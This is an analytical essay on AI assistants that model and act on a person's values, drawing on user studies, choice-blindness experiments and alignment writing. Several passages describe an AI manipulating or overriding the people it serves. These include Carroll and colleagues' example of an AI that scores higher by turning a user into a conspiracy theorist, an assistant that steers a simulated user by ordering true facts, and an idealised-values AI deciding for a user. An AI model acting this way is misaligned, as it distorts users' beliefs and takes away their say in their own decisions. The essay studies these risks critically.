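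Participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire answers and one from the AI's. Fifteen chose their own and five chose the AI's. If the charts had been impossible to tell apart, about ten would have chosen each. In 63.6 per cent of cases, the AI's answer was within one point of the person's. That is only moderately good, since two numbers picked at random from 1 to 6 are that close 44 per cent of the time.

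The five people who preferred the AI's chart hadn't yet read its reasons for the scores, so those reasons can't have persuaded them. But they had just spent most of an hour looking at other things the AI had made from their chats, so they weren't entirely free of its influence. Three of them gave explanations that suggest the questionnaire measured them poorly, which is a much weaker claim than that the AI knew them better than they knew themselves. One woman had misread several survey questions. Another said that Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale, and that she would be more opinionated if she took the survey again. A man said the AI did best on questions where he had felt that his answer depended on the situation.

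Persuasion was easier to see when participants next read the AI's reasons. One man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6 for importance. The AI had rated it 2, saying he didn't really think about it, but the subject had never come up in the chats. When he read the AI's reason, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues treat his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The AI had wrongly inferred from his silence that he didn't care about the subject, and he seems to have accepted that inference.

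A woman who had rated caring for nature at 5 also saw that the AI had given her a 2. She said she did care a lot, but admitted that she wasn't doing much about it. That may have been an honest correction, but to an observer it looks just like the man's case, because both people read a fluent explanation and reconsidered. Yun, Taranova and colleagues later reported in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) that some participants revised their view of themselves on the spot, and that several noticed themselves doing it.

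People did reject visibly silly reasoning. One man laughed when the AI cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. Still, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn against treating such judgements as proof that the portraits were accurate. The group was also small and young, with an average age of 23.

A better experiment could separate knowledge from persuasion. Researchers could give some participants a false chart, with equally fluent reasons drawn from their real messages. If people accepted the false charts about as often as the true ones, their acceptance would show only that the reasons were convincing. Researchers could also keep the AI's chart secret and see whether it predicted a person's later choices better than the person's own answers did. If it did, the AI would have known something the person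 hadn't reported. (As with the cigarettes Ana wishes she didn't buy, this still wouldn't prove that it had found a value.)

### Arguing for the opposite view

The psychologists Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tried something close to the false chart in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it.

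Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13 per cent of cases. Including those who later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. People did somewhat better when they had unlimited time to choose, but most still missed the swap.

Their reasons for "choosing" the wrong face were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held wasn't smiling. So the original preference sometimes still affected what people said, even when they hadn't noticed the swap. Johansson and Hall call the effect choice blindness.

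So Ana's being able to give a good reason for a choice doesn't show that she made it. But few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, and we would expect them to be more careful about their moral views.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this on 160 people in a Swedish park. Participants rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about issues then in the news, such as whether governments should be able to monitor e-mail to fight crime. The experimenters had lightly glued a slip of paper over part of the first page. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off, exposing reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail now appeared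 to have strongly agreed that they should.

The experimenters asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, after reversing two of them. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who didn't know the original answers.

People caught more reversals of views they had expressed strongly, but they still missed 31 per cent when they had marked 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else. Politically active people were better at noticing reversals on issues in the news than on general principles.

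Participants missed about 53 per cent of all the reversals. Suppose Ana accepted every correct description her assistant gave of her values, and 53 per cent of the reversed ones. If half the descriptions were reversed, only about 65 per cent of those she accepted would be correct.

People may check an AI portrait better than that figure suggests. Hall's participants had filled in the form themselves minutes earlier and had no reason to doubt it. Ana would know that the assistant was guessing, and might read its description more sceptically. But the assistant can support its guess by quoting her own messages, which she may trust about as much as a form in her own handwriting.

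Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that their participants had no real moral views, because it would mean that about half of Swedes had no views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that the results may partly reflect flexibility and openness to change. Many people can see merit in both sides of a hard question. Ana can see the case for both cities, and because she could argue sincerely for either, she is easier to mislead about which one she favoured.

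### The same dilemma on another day

Ana might also give different answers on different days without anyone tricking her. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They ran one study with 30 people and another with 82, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients among dozens of others, with only the order and layout of those six changed.

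When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals almost never changed their answers. On controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. In one controversial pair, the first patient stood to gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while the second stood to gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants split 53 to 47 in favour of the first patient, and each person gave their own more frequent answer 86 per cent of the time on average.

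Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back to change fewer than 2 per cent of them, so careless clicks probably don't explain much of the variation. Their answers varied more between sessions on the pairs they found harder. Boerstler and colleagues also found that statistical models fitted to one session's answers made significantly different predictions from models fitted to another's.

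If Ana gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, two of her answers will match only about 76 per cent of the time. If a model recorded her answer perfectly on Monday and she checked it on Friday, it would look wrong about a quarter of the time. Whether she accepts or rejects a description is therefore only weak evidence about whether the model is right. The evidence is weakest for hard decisions, which the model's designers would most like her to check.

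Asking several times helps with this problem. An assistant can ask Ana again next week, while a P4 can't ask an unconscious patient. If she gives the same answer in five sessions, it probably isn't the result of a passing mood. But repetition doesn't help if she has adopted a mistaken description of herself and sincerely repeats it. And if her answers keep changing, she may have no settled preference for the model to get right.

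### How predictions can come true

The checks so far depend on Ana staying much the same while the assistant studies her. In practice, the assistant learns from her, makes suggestions, and then learns from how she responds to them.

Suppose Ana likes Thai and Italian food equally, but in the first month she happens to order Thai 12 times out of 20. The assistant predicts that she prefers Thai and puts Thai restaurants at the top of her screen. She is usually tired by dinner time and takes whatever is at the top 70 per cent of the time, so the next month she orders Thai 14 times out of 20. The prediction matched 60 per cent of her orders in the first month and 70 per cent in the second, so the assistant becomes more confident that she prefers Thai, even though she still likes both equally.

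Her taste may then change to match, as the film viewer's did in Villiger's streaming example. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people came to like options more after choosing them and less after rejecting them, though it notes this finding has critics. After a year, Ana might truthfully tell the assistant that she prefers Thai food, but that wouldn't show she preferred it when the assistant first predicted she did.

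Studies of writing assistants offer some evidence about this process. In early experiments, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that an assistant that favoured one side could shift what people wrote and what they believed afterwards, often without their noticing. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens. They interviewed 19 people who had just used such an assistant to write about whether social media is good for society, and analysed 1,291 writing sessions.

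The assistant offered text whenever the writer paused, typically for two seconds. Writers often judged a suggestion before they had worked out their own ideas, then built on it. A topic was much more likely to appear in the final essay if the writer had seen suggestions about it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Yet the writers felt fully in control, because they could always edit the result. The size of the effect may not carry over to current products, because the assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, which is now very old, and the researchers had deliberately made it one-sided, but the study does show that feeling in control is poor evidence that a person hasn't been influenced.

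*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. In it, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 readers judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs AI had helped with. Writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they had AI help. They objected to many of these distortions, but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about the distortions.

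This differs from choice blindness because these people knew the text misrepresented them and still chose it. The researchers also trained reward models, which score text so that developers can improve an AI, to reduce the distortions writers disliked. That worked, but writers then accepted the AI's text less often. A company that improves its assistant based on how often Ana accepts its drafts could therefore make the drafts less like her. If the assistant also learns her values from the emails she sends, its model of her will be more opinionated than she is.

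### An AI that scores better by changing people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the feedback problem in mathematical form. Standard methods give an AI one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let its scores depend on the person's current state of mind, θ, which the AI can affect. If the AI tries to please the person at every step, it maximises

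U = R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …

Here a₀ is the AI's first action and R_θ₀(a₀) is how the person rates it in the state of mind she has at that moment, and so on for each later step. (The full version also includes the state of the world.)

In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates the idea and rates it at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the totals are:

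| Number of steps | Leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

Over three steps or more, the AI does better by changing Bob. Training that rewards high ratings over a long enough period is enough to make it do this, even if it has no wish to manipulate him. If its designers ask Bob at the end whether the AI serves his values, he will say that it does.

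The designers could instead score everything by Bob's original preferences. The AI would then leave him alone, which seems right. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have grown out of them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy habits of thought, and then keeps encouraging those habits.

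They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI would often do nothing. Having the AI look only a step or two ahead removes the incentive in Bob's case but can create other incentives to influence people. The mathematics also can't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose Ana hates her first week of piano practice and later loves playing. An assistant that nagged her to practise could receive the same scores as the one that showed Bob conspiracy theories. To say which assistant did wrong, someone has to decide which changes in a person are legitimate.

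### Value judgements in real conversations

Bob is fictional, but researchers have also looked for distorted values among real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

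They illustrate the difference with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature without her noticing, which would distort her value judgement. Or she might still want to save the forest but send an AI-written public comment that fails to express her view.

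The most common severe risk of this kind was false beliefs, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe risks to value judgements were rarer still. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some of these, the AI called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to them.

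Sharma and colleagues hold that an AI can change what people do without distorting their values. They also consider it harmless to lose a skill, as sailors did when satellite navigation replaced steering by the stars, unless people need that skill to understand the world, judge what matters or act on their values. Deferring to someone isn't necessarily a distortion either, since children defer to parents and some adults choose to defer. By this standard, Ana could let her assistant choose her insurance for the rest of her life without distorting her values.

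The analysis mostly measures potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user valued beforehand or did afterwards. It did find some signs of actual harm, as a few users sent messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But regret can only reveal cases where the person's old values survived, so it would miss someone like Bob, whose old values did not.

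The study also looked at one conversation at a time, which is a reasonable way to find an AI that tells someone to leave her husband but would miss ten years of small suggestions about where Ana should live. The low rate is therefore good evidence that blatant cases are uncommon, but little evidence about gradual ones. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, which is another reason not to treat their approval as a check.

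### Friends, parents and advertisers

Other people shape Ana's values all the time. Her father taught her thrift, a friend may have got her interested in opera, and advertisers have tried all her life to make her want things. Nobody concludes from this that she has no values of her own, so it may seem unfair to hold an assistant to a higher standard.

Yun and colleagues reply that people can usually understand why another person is trying to influence them, and have evolved ways of sensing when something is wrong. A chatbot's objectives, they argue, are hidden in its training, and it has no reputation or feelings at stake. This is partly convincing, since Ana knows that her mother wants her to stay and can allow for it. But people often fail to spot a liar, and an advertisement can't show embarrassment either. The company behind an assistant also has a reputation to lose.

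A more important difference between a friend and an assistant with a value model is that the assistant can use the results of its own influence as evidence when it decides for Ana. If it gets her to love hiking, it can record that love, treat it as proof of what she always wanted, and use it to answer a job offer from a town in the mountains.

Ana's friends and relatives also disagree with each other. Her mother wants her to stay, her sister thinks she should go, and each gives her a reason to question the other. But if one assistant sorts her messages, drafts her replies and picks her news, a mistake about her can affect all three, and she has fewer chances to notice it.

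Parents are the hardest comparison, because they shape a child's values, judge what she wants and decide for her. People accept this because a young child can't yet decide for herself, and they expect the parents to stop as she grows up. Ana is already an adult, so this reason doesn't apply to her. Her assistant's influence would be more like a friend's if she could see what it had suggested, and if it tested its model on choices it hadn't influenced.

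## Deciding by what a person would want if they were wiser

The designers of an assistant like Ana's have good reason not to rely on her present values. Some may rest on false beliefs, some conflict with each other, and she might argue sincerely for either side of a hard question. The designers could instead have the assistant work out and act on her idealised values, the philosophers' term for what she would want if she were better informed, more reflective or more consistent.

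The mildest case is correcting for a factual mistake, and hardly anyone objects to it. Ana is thirsty and reaches for a glass that she thinks holds water, but it holds drain cleaner. An assistant that deferred to her choice of glass would ignore her reason for choosing it, which was to drink water.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. A helper could tell Fred where it is, open both boxes for him, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Fred can get his diamond in each case, but after the quiet switch he will go on trusting his guesses about boxes. So even when it is obvious what someone would want, a helper has to decide how much to involve them.

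### From a glass of water to ten thousand years

An assistant can correct much more than a belief about a glass.

| What the assistant corrects | What that means for Ana | What she might say if it told her now |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief | The glass holds drain cleaner | "Thank you" |
| A mistake about her own motives | She wants the job mainly to impress an old rival | "I suppose that's true" |
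| A desire she wishes she didn't have | She hopes her sister's business fails | "Please don't act on that" |
| A conflict between her values | After a year of thought, she would put teaching ahead of living near her mother | "Would I?" |
| The limits of her mind | With far greater intelligence, she would want something she can't now understand | "What does that mean?" |
| The limits of her life | A simulated copy of her reaches a conclusion after ten thousand years of reflection | "Who is that?" |

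Yudkowsky calls this progression "distance". At a short distance, a person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. He puts a version of the third row at medium distance. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition.

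Correcting Ana's belief about the glass doesn't change her aim. She wanted water all along, so anyone can check the correction against that. When the assistant settles the conflict between teaching and her mother, it has no fixed aim to check against, because the conflict is about what her aim should be. If Ana spent the year thinking and chose teaching, the result would be hers, but if a simulated copy does the thinking, she receives a conclusion that she might have reached. The result therefore starts to become less hers well before the copy has spent ten thousand years reflecting.

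### The fully informed adviser

Philosophers debated idealised values long before anyone proposed building them into an AI. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person depends on what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

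Railton treats the informed self as an adviser and asks what that self would want for the actual person in that person's situation. This avoids the mistake of choosing what the informed self would want for itself. A fully informed Ana would not need a map of the new city, since she would already know every street, but she would want the real Ana to carry one.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could be such an adviser. To compare all the lives open to Ana, the adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one. But some experiences exclude others. Someone who remembers thirty years in a large city can't also know what it is like never to have left a village. Sobel considered having the adviser live each life in turn, forgetting the earlier ones each time. The adviser would still have to recall and compare them all at the end, and it isn't clear that one person could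 do this without distorting some of them.

The adviser may also be very unlike the person being advised. Rosati asked why a person should accept the adviser's authority if all this information has transformed the adviser's personality. Sobel pointed out that an adviser used to a far richer life might see the actual person's life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and might even wish her dead.

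David Velleman raised a different objection, aimed at Richard Brandt's version of the theory, in which a rational desire is one that would survive vivid exposure to the facts. People can describe the same fact in many ways, and each may affect a desire differently. Ana might react differently to "four hours by train from Mum" and "home in time for Sunday lunch", though both could be accurate and neither is the single ideal way to tell her.

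These objections barely weaken the advice about milk, because a doctor knows enough to give it. They are a much more serious problem for anyone who wants a complete ranking of the lives Ana could lead.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed using idealised values as the starting goal of an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The AI would work out what humankind would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would model individual minds and estimate how new knowledge or long reflection would change people's wishes. It would also model how people would influence each other, because nobody develops in isolation.

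When working out what a person would want if they were wiser, the AI would keep track of two problems, spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone's later wishes depend on chance. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about not getting a banana but wouldn't want it if they got it.

The AI would then act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, or cohered. Strong and settled wishes would count for more, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open.

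Yudkowsky knew that such an AI might end up running people's lives, and he suggested several safeguards:

- It should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's incomprehensibly distant selves would probably treasure cheesecake, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a fair reason to stop anyone destroying it all.
- If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI shouldn't guess. It should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.
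- It should set a few background rules that people can learn, and shouldn't optimise the details of each life.
- Someone acting as a Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome before the AI starts, and answer only yes or no.

The safeguards are weaker than they look. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky reclassified the rules about agreement as features of a pleasant future that needn't be in the AI's starting instructions. He feared that a rule requiring compromise would be almost impossible to remove by compromise. He also refused to include a list of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. If 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, and he admitted that his design didn't prevent this. Only the Last Judge could then stop them, and he wasn't sure the final theory would include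 one.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, says the proposal should be attempted only with an extremely advanced AI, and only if its builders are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated goals. The proposal was never meant for a personal assistant, and an AI that followed it would probably let Ana answer her job offer herself.

### When a stronger mind settles everything

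In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), an AI gets almost everything right. It moves men to Mars and women to Venus and gives them near-perfect companions, because it predicts that they will be happier than they were with each other. The main character, a married man, is horrified, even though he can tell that he might come to love the companion the AI has made for him.

A defender of idealised values could say that this AI pursued the wrong goal, because it maximised a kind of happiness, while the man's idealised values would surely have included his marriage. In the essay *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky considers what people could lose even if the AI gave them exactly what they wanted.

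Suppose an AI wants Ana to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. It seems to have done almost nothing. But if it had predicted that she would earn nothing, it would have given her the whole million. Compare this with an AI that gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does:

| The AI's policy | Ana's total if she earns nothing | Ana's total if she earns $999,750 |
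|---|---|---|
| Make up the difference to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Give her $1,000,000 regardless | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI gives her far more but leaves her more control, because every dollar she earns adds to her total. Under the first AI's policy, her work doesn't change how much she ends up with. One of the essay's two imagined speakers objects that this makes the value of a gift depend on how the AI decided to give it, even when the amount is the same. The other accepts this, because people sometimes care how they reach a result as well as what it is.

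The example is useful because the AI never overrides a choice. Ana works as hard as she likes and gets the promised amount, but she loses the connection between her decisions and how her life turns out. A more accurate AI could weaken that connection further.

Yudkowsky's tentative remedy is to improve the rules of the world and let people use them. People learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes instead of pleading for an exception. Stable rules still shape people's lives, but they don't change to cancel out what each person does. This approach works better for reducing disease than for helping someone with her particular problems, which is a personal assistant's job.

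### Who chooses the procedure

Ana's values could be idealised in many ways. She could learn every relevant fact, think calmly for a year, debate with copies of herself, or become much more intelligent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that these procedures may lead her to different values, and that only her own choice makes one of them authoritative.

Carlsmith starts with an imaginary robot that has "maximise paperclips" written in one part of its program. Engineers could make it cleverer without changing that goal. People don't store their goals separately from their habits, beliefs and reactions, so no one can hold a person's values fixed while improving the rest of them. On the theory Carlsmith is examining, whatever a person would value after going through the improvement procedure is what they ought to value, so the choice of procedure matters a great deal.

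Giving Ana all the facts may not be neutral, because the order in which she learns them could matter, and facts alone don't determine how much weight she should give a general principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists without giving them any false information. If Ana tries to be generous now but would be glad to have become an egoist after reading it, the facts don't settle whether the novel would enlighten or corrupt her.

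Using the procedure that Ana now prefers doesn't solve the problem either, because she may be torn between several or wrong about the one she favours. Asking her idealised self to pick the procedure is circular, and far too many procedures would pass that test. For example, if someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would probably believe afterwards that the brainwashing had made her see clearly.

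Carlsmith suggests treating possible future selves as advisers. Ana can ask what a calmer or better-informed version of herself would say and decide how far to trust it. He also allows that many ways of idealising a person might agree about a lot. Hardly any plausible improved version of Ana would want to spend her life eating bricks, so idealisation can still rule some things out.

Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition can use that concession to argue that if every reasonable procedure leads to a world that people would love, it may not matter much which one an AI runs. This reply is strong when the alternative is human extinction, but weaker for Ana's job offer, because the reasonable procedures could disagree about whether she should take the job.

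### Steering a simulation with true facts

Anyone who controls what a simulated person hears may be able to control what she concludes without lying to her. Suppose a simulated Ana hears six true facts about the job offer, three in favour of going and three in favour of staying, each worth 2 points. Like many people, she gives half weight to any fact that goes against her current leaning.

If the AI begins with the three facts in favour of going, her score rises to +6. The other three facts then bring it down to +3, so she accepts. In the opposite order, she ends at −3 and declines. Alternating between the sides doesn't help, because whichever side goes first still wins by 3 points. The AI could run every order, but she would accept in as many simulations as she would decline.

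A recruitment company's assistant could therefore get the answer it wanted and truthfully report that Ana had considered everything. An honest AI would have the same problem, because it has to present the information in some order. It might be unable to tell whether it was informing the simulation or manipulating it, since people's biases aren't neatly separated from the rest of their reasoning.

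The AI could remove the bias and run the simulation again. But, as with Sunstein's choice engine, someone has to decide what counts as a bias. If the facts are too complicated for Ana to understand, the AI also has to make the simulation more intelligent and choose which parts of her personality to keep.

### Copies that run for a long time

Some AI safety proposals would have an AI do whatever a copy of a particular person would decide after thinking for thousands of years. Stuart Armstrong objects that this makes value drift likely. The copy's values could change gradually as it thinks, without anyone deciding that they should.

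He contrasts it with having ten copies of himself work on ten theorems for a week each and return proofs or counterexamples. The theorem task is much safer because it is short and narrow, and because other people can check the results. When a copy reports what it now thinks is good, there is no proof to check.

One commenter suggested that the copy could spend its first few years working out how to protect itself from drift. Armstrong replied that he would expect to fail at this with only the resources inside the simulation, though a group might manage it. He also pointed out that nobody would think it wise to lock safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years and then adopt whatever they came up with. A simulation could be far stranger than the house. The commenter's best reply was that the real world may soon become just as disorienting, so a carefully designed simulation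 could be the safer place to think.

A 2025 proposal described as "uploading with more steps" would make the AI itself a model of one person. Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer. Engineers would train the model to imitate her closely enough that it reasoned and cared about things as she does, and it would then act and gain power. The proposer thinks human values are roughly as complicated as the minds that hold them, so working out what someone wants more or less requires running a model of her mind. The engineers would not have to separate her values from her mistakes, but the model would copy both.

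Critics doubted that imitation would work in situations unlike those in the training data. Tests of digital twins so far give this worry some support, since the twins did worst on unfamiliar questions, and a very powerful AI would face almost entirely unfamiliar ones. Critics also asked what would happen if power corrupted the copy, or if the people chosen for copying had unusual views. Someone might also want to flourish herself and take no comfort from a copy flourishing.

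The proposer replied that AI systems are getting better at handling unfamiliar situations, that engineers could carefully choose the first people to copy, and that laws could restrain a society of copies. The main aim was to stop AI from killing everyone. An imperfect copy of a decent person might well serve that aim better than an AI with no human values, but Ana still wouldn't be the one making her copy's decisions.

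The proposer also mentioned a much more modest use. A model that predicted a person's thinking only twenty seconds ahead could warn her before she took a step in her reasoning that she would soon regret. She would quickly find out whether the model was right.

### Why the charge of paternalism grows

As idealisation goes further, the assistant moves from correcting Ana's means to correcting her ends. The result also depends more on the designers' choices, such as how long the simulation runs and which biases they remove. Ana's objections start to count for less. She can refute a claim about what is in the glass by smelling it, but if she rejects her wiser self's conclusions, the assistant can attribute that to her not being wise yet.

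In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what those people actually say and coerce them in the name of the people's own freedom. An AI that could simulate a person's wiser self in detail would make such a claim sound much more scientific.

*Being nicer than Clippy* describes a man called Jim who drinks and watches trashy television, and would get more pleasure from Mozart. Carlsmith calls preferences about what other people do within their own sphere "meddling preferences", and he argues that a liberal would normally leave Jim alone. An assistant with a model of an idealised Jim could deny that it was meddling because a wiser Jim would want the Mozart, even though the real Jim has never wanted it and how he spends his evening is still his choice.

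Defenders answer that an AI that never corrects people's wishes will serve their mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway when Fred orders it to stop arguing. He sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. The genie respects Fred's decision only in the sense that it follows his order, even though he doesn't grasp the danger.

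Yet when one human helps another, Yudkowsky wants a much stricter rule. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper must accept his decision. Yudkowsky thinks people predict each other's deeper wishes too unreliably and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He exempts a sufficiently capable AI, but an assistant like Ana's doesn't qualify, because it would also be unreliable and the company behind it might also be fond of interfering.

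The defenders are right about the glass, and about any mistake that Ana would recognise within seconds of being told. Their argument gets weaker the longer the explanation she would need. It also supports warning her about the job better than it supports declining it on her behalf.

### Fixing values at one moment

An AI that serves a person's present values can also make those values harder to outgrow, as with the therapy chatbot that Carroll and colleagues imagine. This is called value lock-in, and it can happen to one person or to a whole society. If Ana cares mostly about her career at 30, and her assistant turns down every invitation that doesn't help her work, she may never find out whether she would have come to want something else.

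Idealisation allows for growth, which seems to solve this, but the assistant has to start from Ana as she is on a particular day. If she has a child four years later, the same procedure might give a different answer. An assistant that treated the first answer as final would hold her to a prediction about a person she did not become.

For an AI acting for all of humanity, Yudkowsky worried most about the programmers' mistakes. He rejected an AI that gave each person what their extrapolated self wanted, because it would need permanent rules about who counts as a person and how people may affect one another, and any error in those rules would last forever. Individuals acting separately could never rewrite the whole system, whereas a collective process could later choose to let individuals go their own way.

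Yudkowsky also worried about giving people alive today a veto over the future. Americans in 1800 would have found much of American life in 2000 shocking, and many of them would have objected to the end of slavery. If they could have vetoed changes over the next two centuries, they might have prevented some of the best ones. He therefore wanted the AI's starting rules to be replaceable, even though that leaves minorities without guaranteed protection at the start.

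Ana faces a small version of this choice when she gives her assistant a standing instruction such as "Never sell my mother's house." The instruction would protect her if the assistant spent years persuading her to move. It would also hinder her if she changed her mind for good reasons of her own, and the assistant can't reliably tell these cases apart.

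## Ways to keep the person in the decision

If an assistant can't tell why Ana has changed her mind about her mother's house, it can usually ask her. The harder questions are which decisions it must bring to her, how long her permission should remain valid, and what should happen once she can no longer answer.

### Asking when unsure

AI researchers often model this problem as an assistance game, an idea that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley set out in 2016. A person and a machine get the same score, which depends on how well things turn out by the person's standards, but the machine starts out uncertain what those standards are. The assistant has a reason to consult Ana, because her answer helps it score better. It also has a reason to let her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misunderstood her.

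Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent confident that Ana would accept the job. A wrong reply would cost her 100, on some scale of how much she would mind, and a question would cost her 5 because it interrupts her evening. If the assistant replies without asking, the expected loss is

(1 − 0.9) × 100 = 10

That is more than 5, so it asks. If Ana has gone to bed ill and a question would cost her 20, it replies without asking. The same sum gives different answers as the model improves:

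| Confidence in the prediction | Expected loss from acting | If a question costs 5 | If a question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | Ask | Ask |
| 90% | 10 | Ask | Act |
| 96% | 4 | Act | Act |

The rule is a good answer to the worry that the prediction might be wrong, provided that the numbers are accurate. An assistant that reports 90 per cent confidence but is right only 70 per cent of the time has an expected loss of 30, so it should have asked even when the interruption counted as a loss of 20. The company also has to decide how much weight to give interruptions, and it may set that weight high if users tend to abandon assistants that interrupt them often. The calculation also assumes that Ana's answer is always correct. If there is a 5 per cent chance that she would regret the answer she gives tonight, asking has an expected loss of 10, made up of 5 for the interruption and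 5 for the possible mistake, which is no better than acting without asking.

But the rule gives Ana no right to be asked. The assistant asks her only when her answer would be useful enough to it to justify asking, so she loses her part in the decision as the model improves. With a perfect model, it would never ask her. The rule therefore doesn't answer the objection from sovereignty, Enoch's term for having the final say.

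Ana or the designers could set a fixed list of reserved decisions, so that the assistant must always ask about jobs, homes, medical treatment and votes. Even at 99.9 per cent confidence it would have to ask about the job, though it could go on using the sum for printer ink. The law in England and Wales already does something similar. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets other people make many decisions for an adult who lacks capacity, but it doesn't let them consent to marriage or vote on her behalf, however well they know her.

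A list needs a rule for when Ana can't be reached. The assistant could write to the company to ask for another day, which keeps the choice open without making it for her. If the company refuses, Ana loses the job, and she may well think that keeping the decision to herself wasn't worth that loss. She could write an exception for that case herself.

The list also misses small decisions that add up to a large one, and no rule about single decisions can fix that. An assistant that never answers a job offer for Ana might still turn down every lunch with a recruiter for three years. No one would put those lunches on the list, but together the refusals could determine where Ana works.

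### Permission given in advance

In January, Ana told the AI to answer her work messages as she would, without setting any limits. A better instruction might read: "Until the end of March, accept or decline meetings of under an hour with people I already work with. Ask me about anything else." She can picture what this covers, and it expires. The expiry date matters because people forget what they have agreed to. With it, the AI would treat her silence in October as withdrawing permission rather than giving it.

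She also needs to be able to revoke the permission before the assistant acts on it. If it sends the acceptance at 11.49 and she tells it to stop at 11.50, her right to revoke does her very little good. Holding important messages for a few hours would help, as would a record of everything still waiting to go out.

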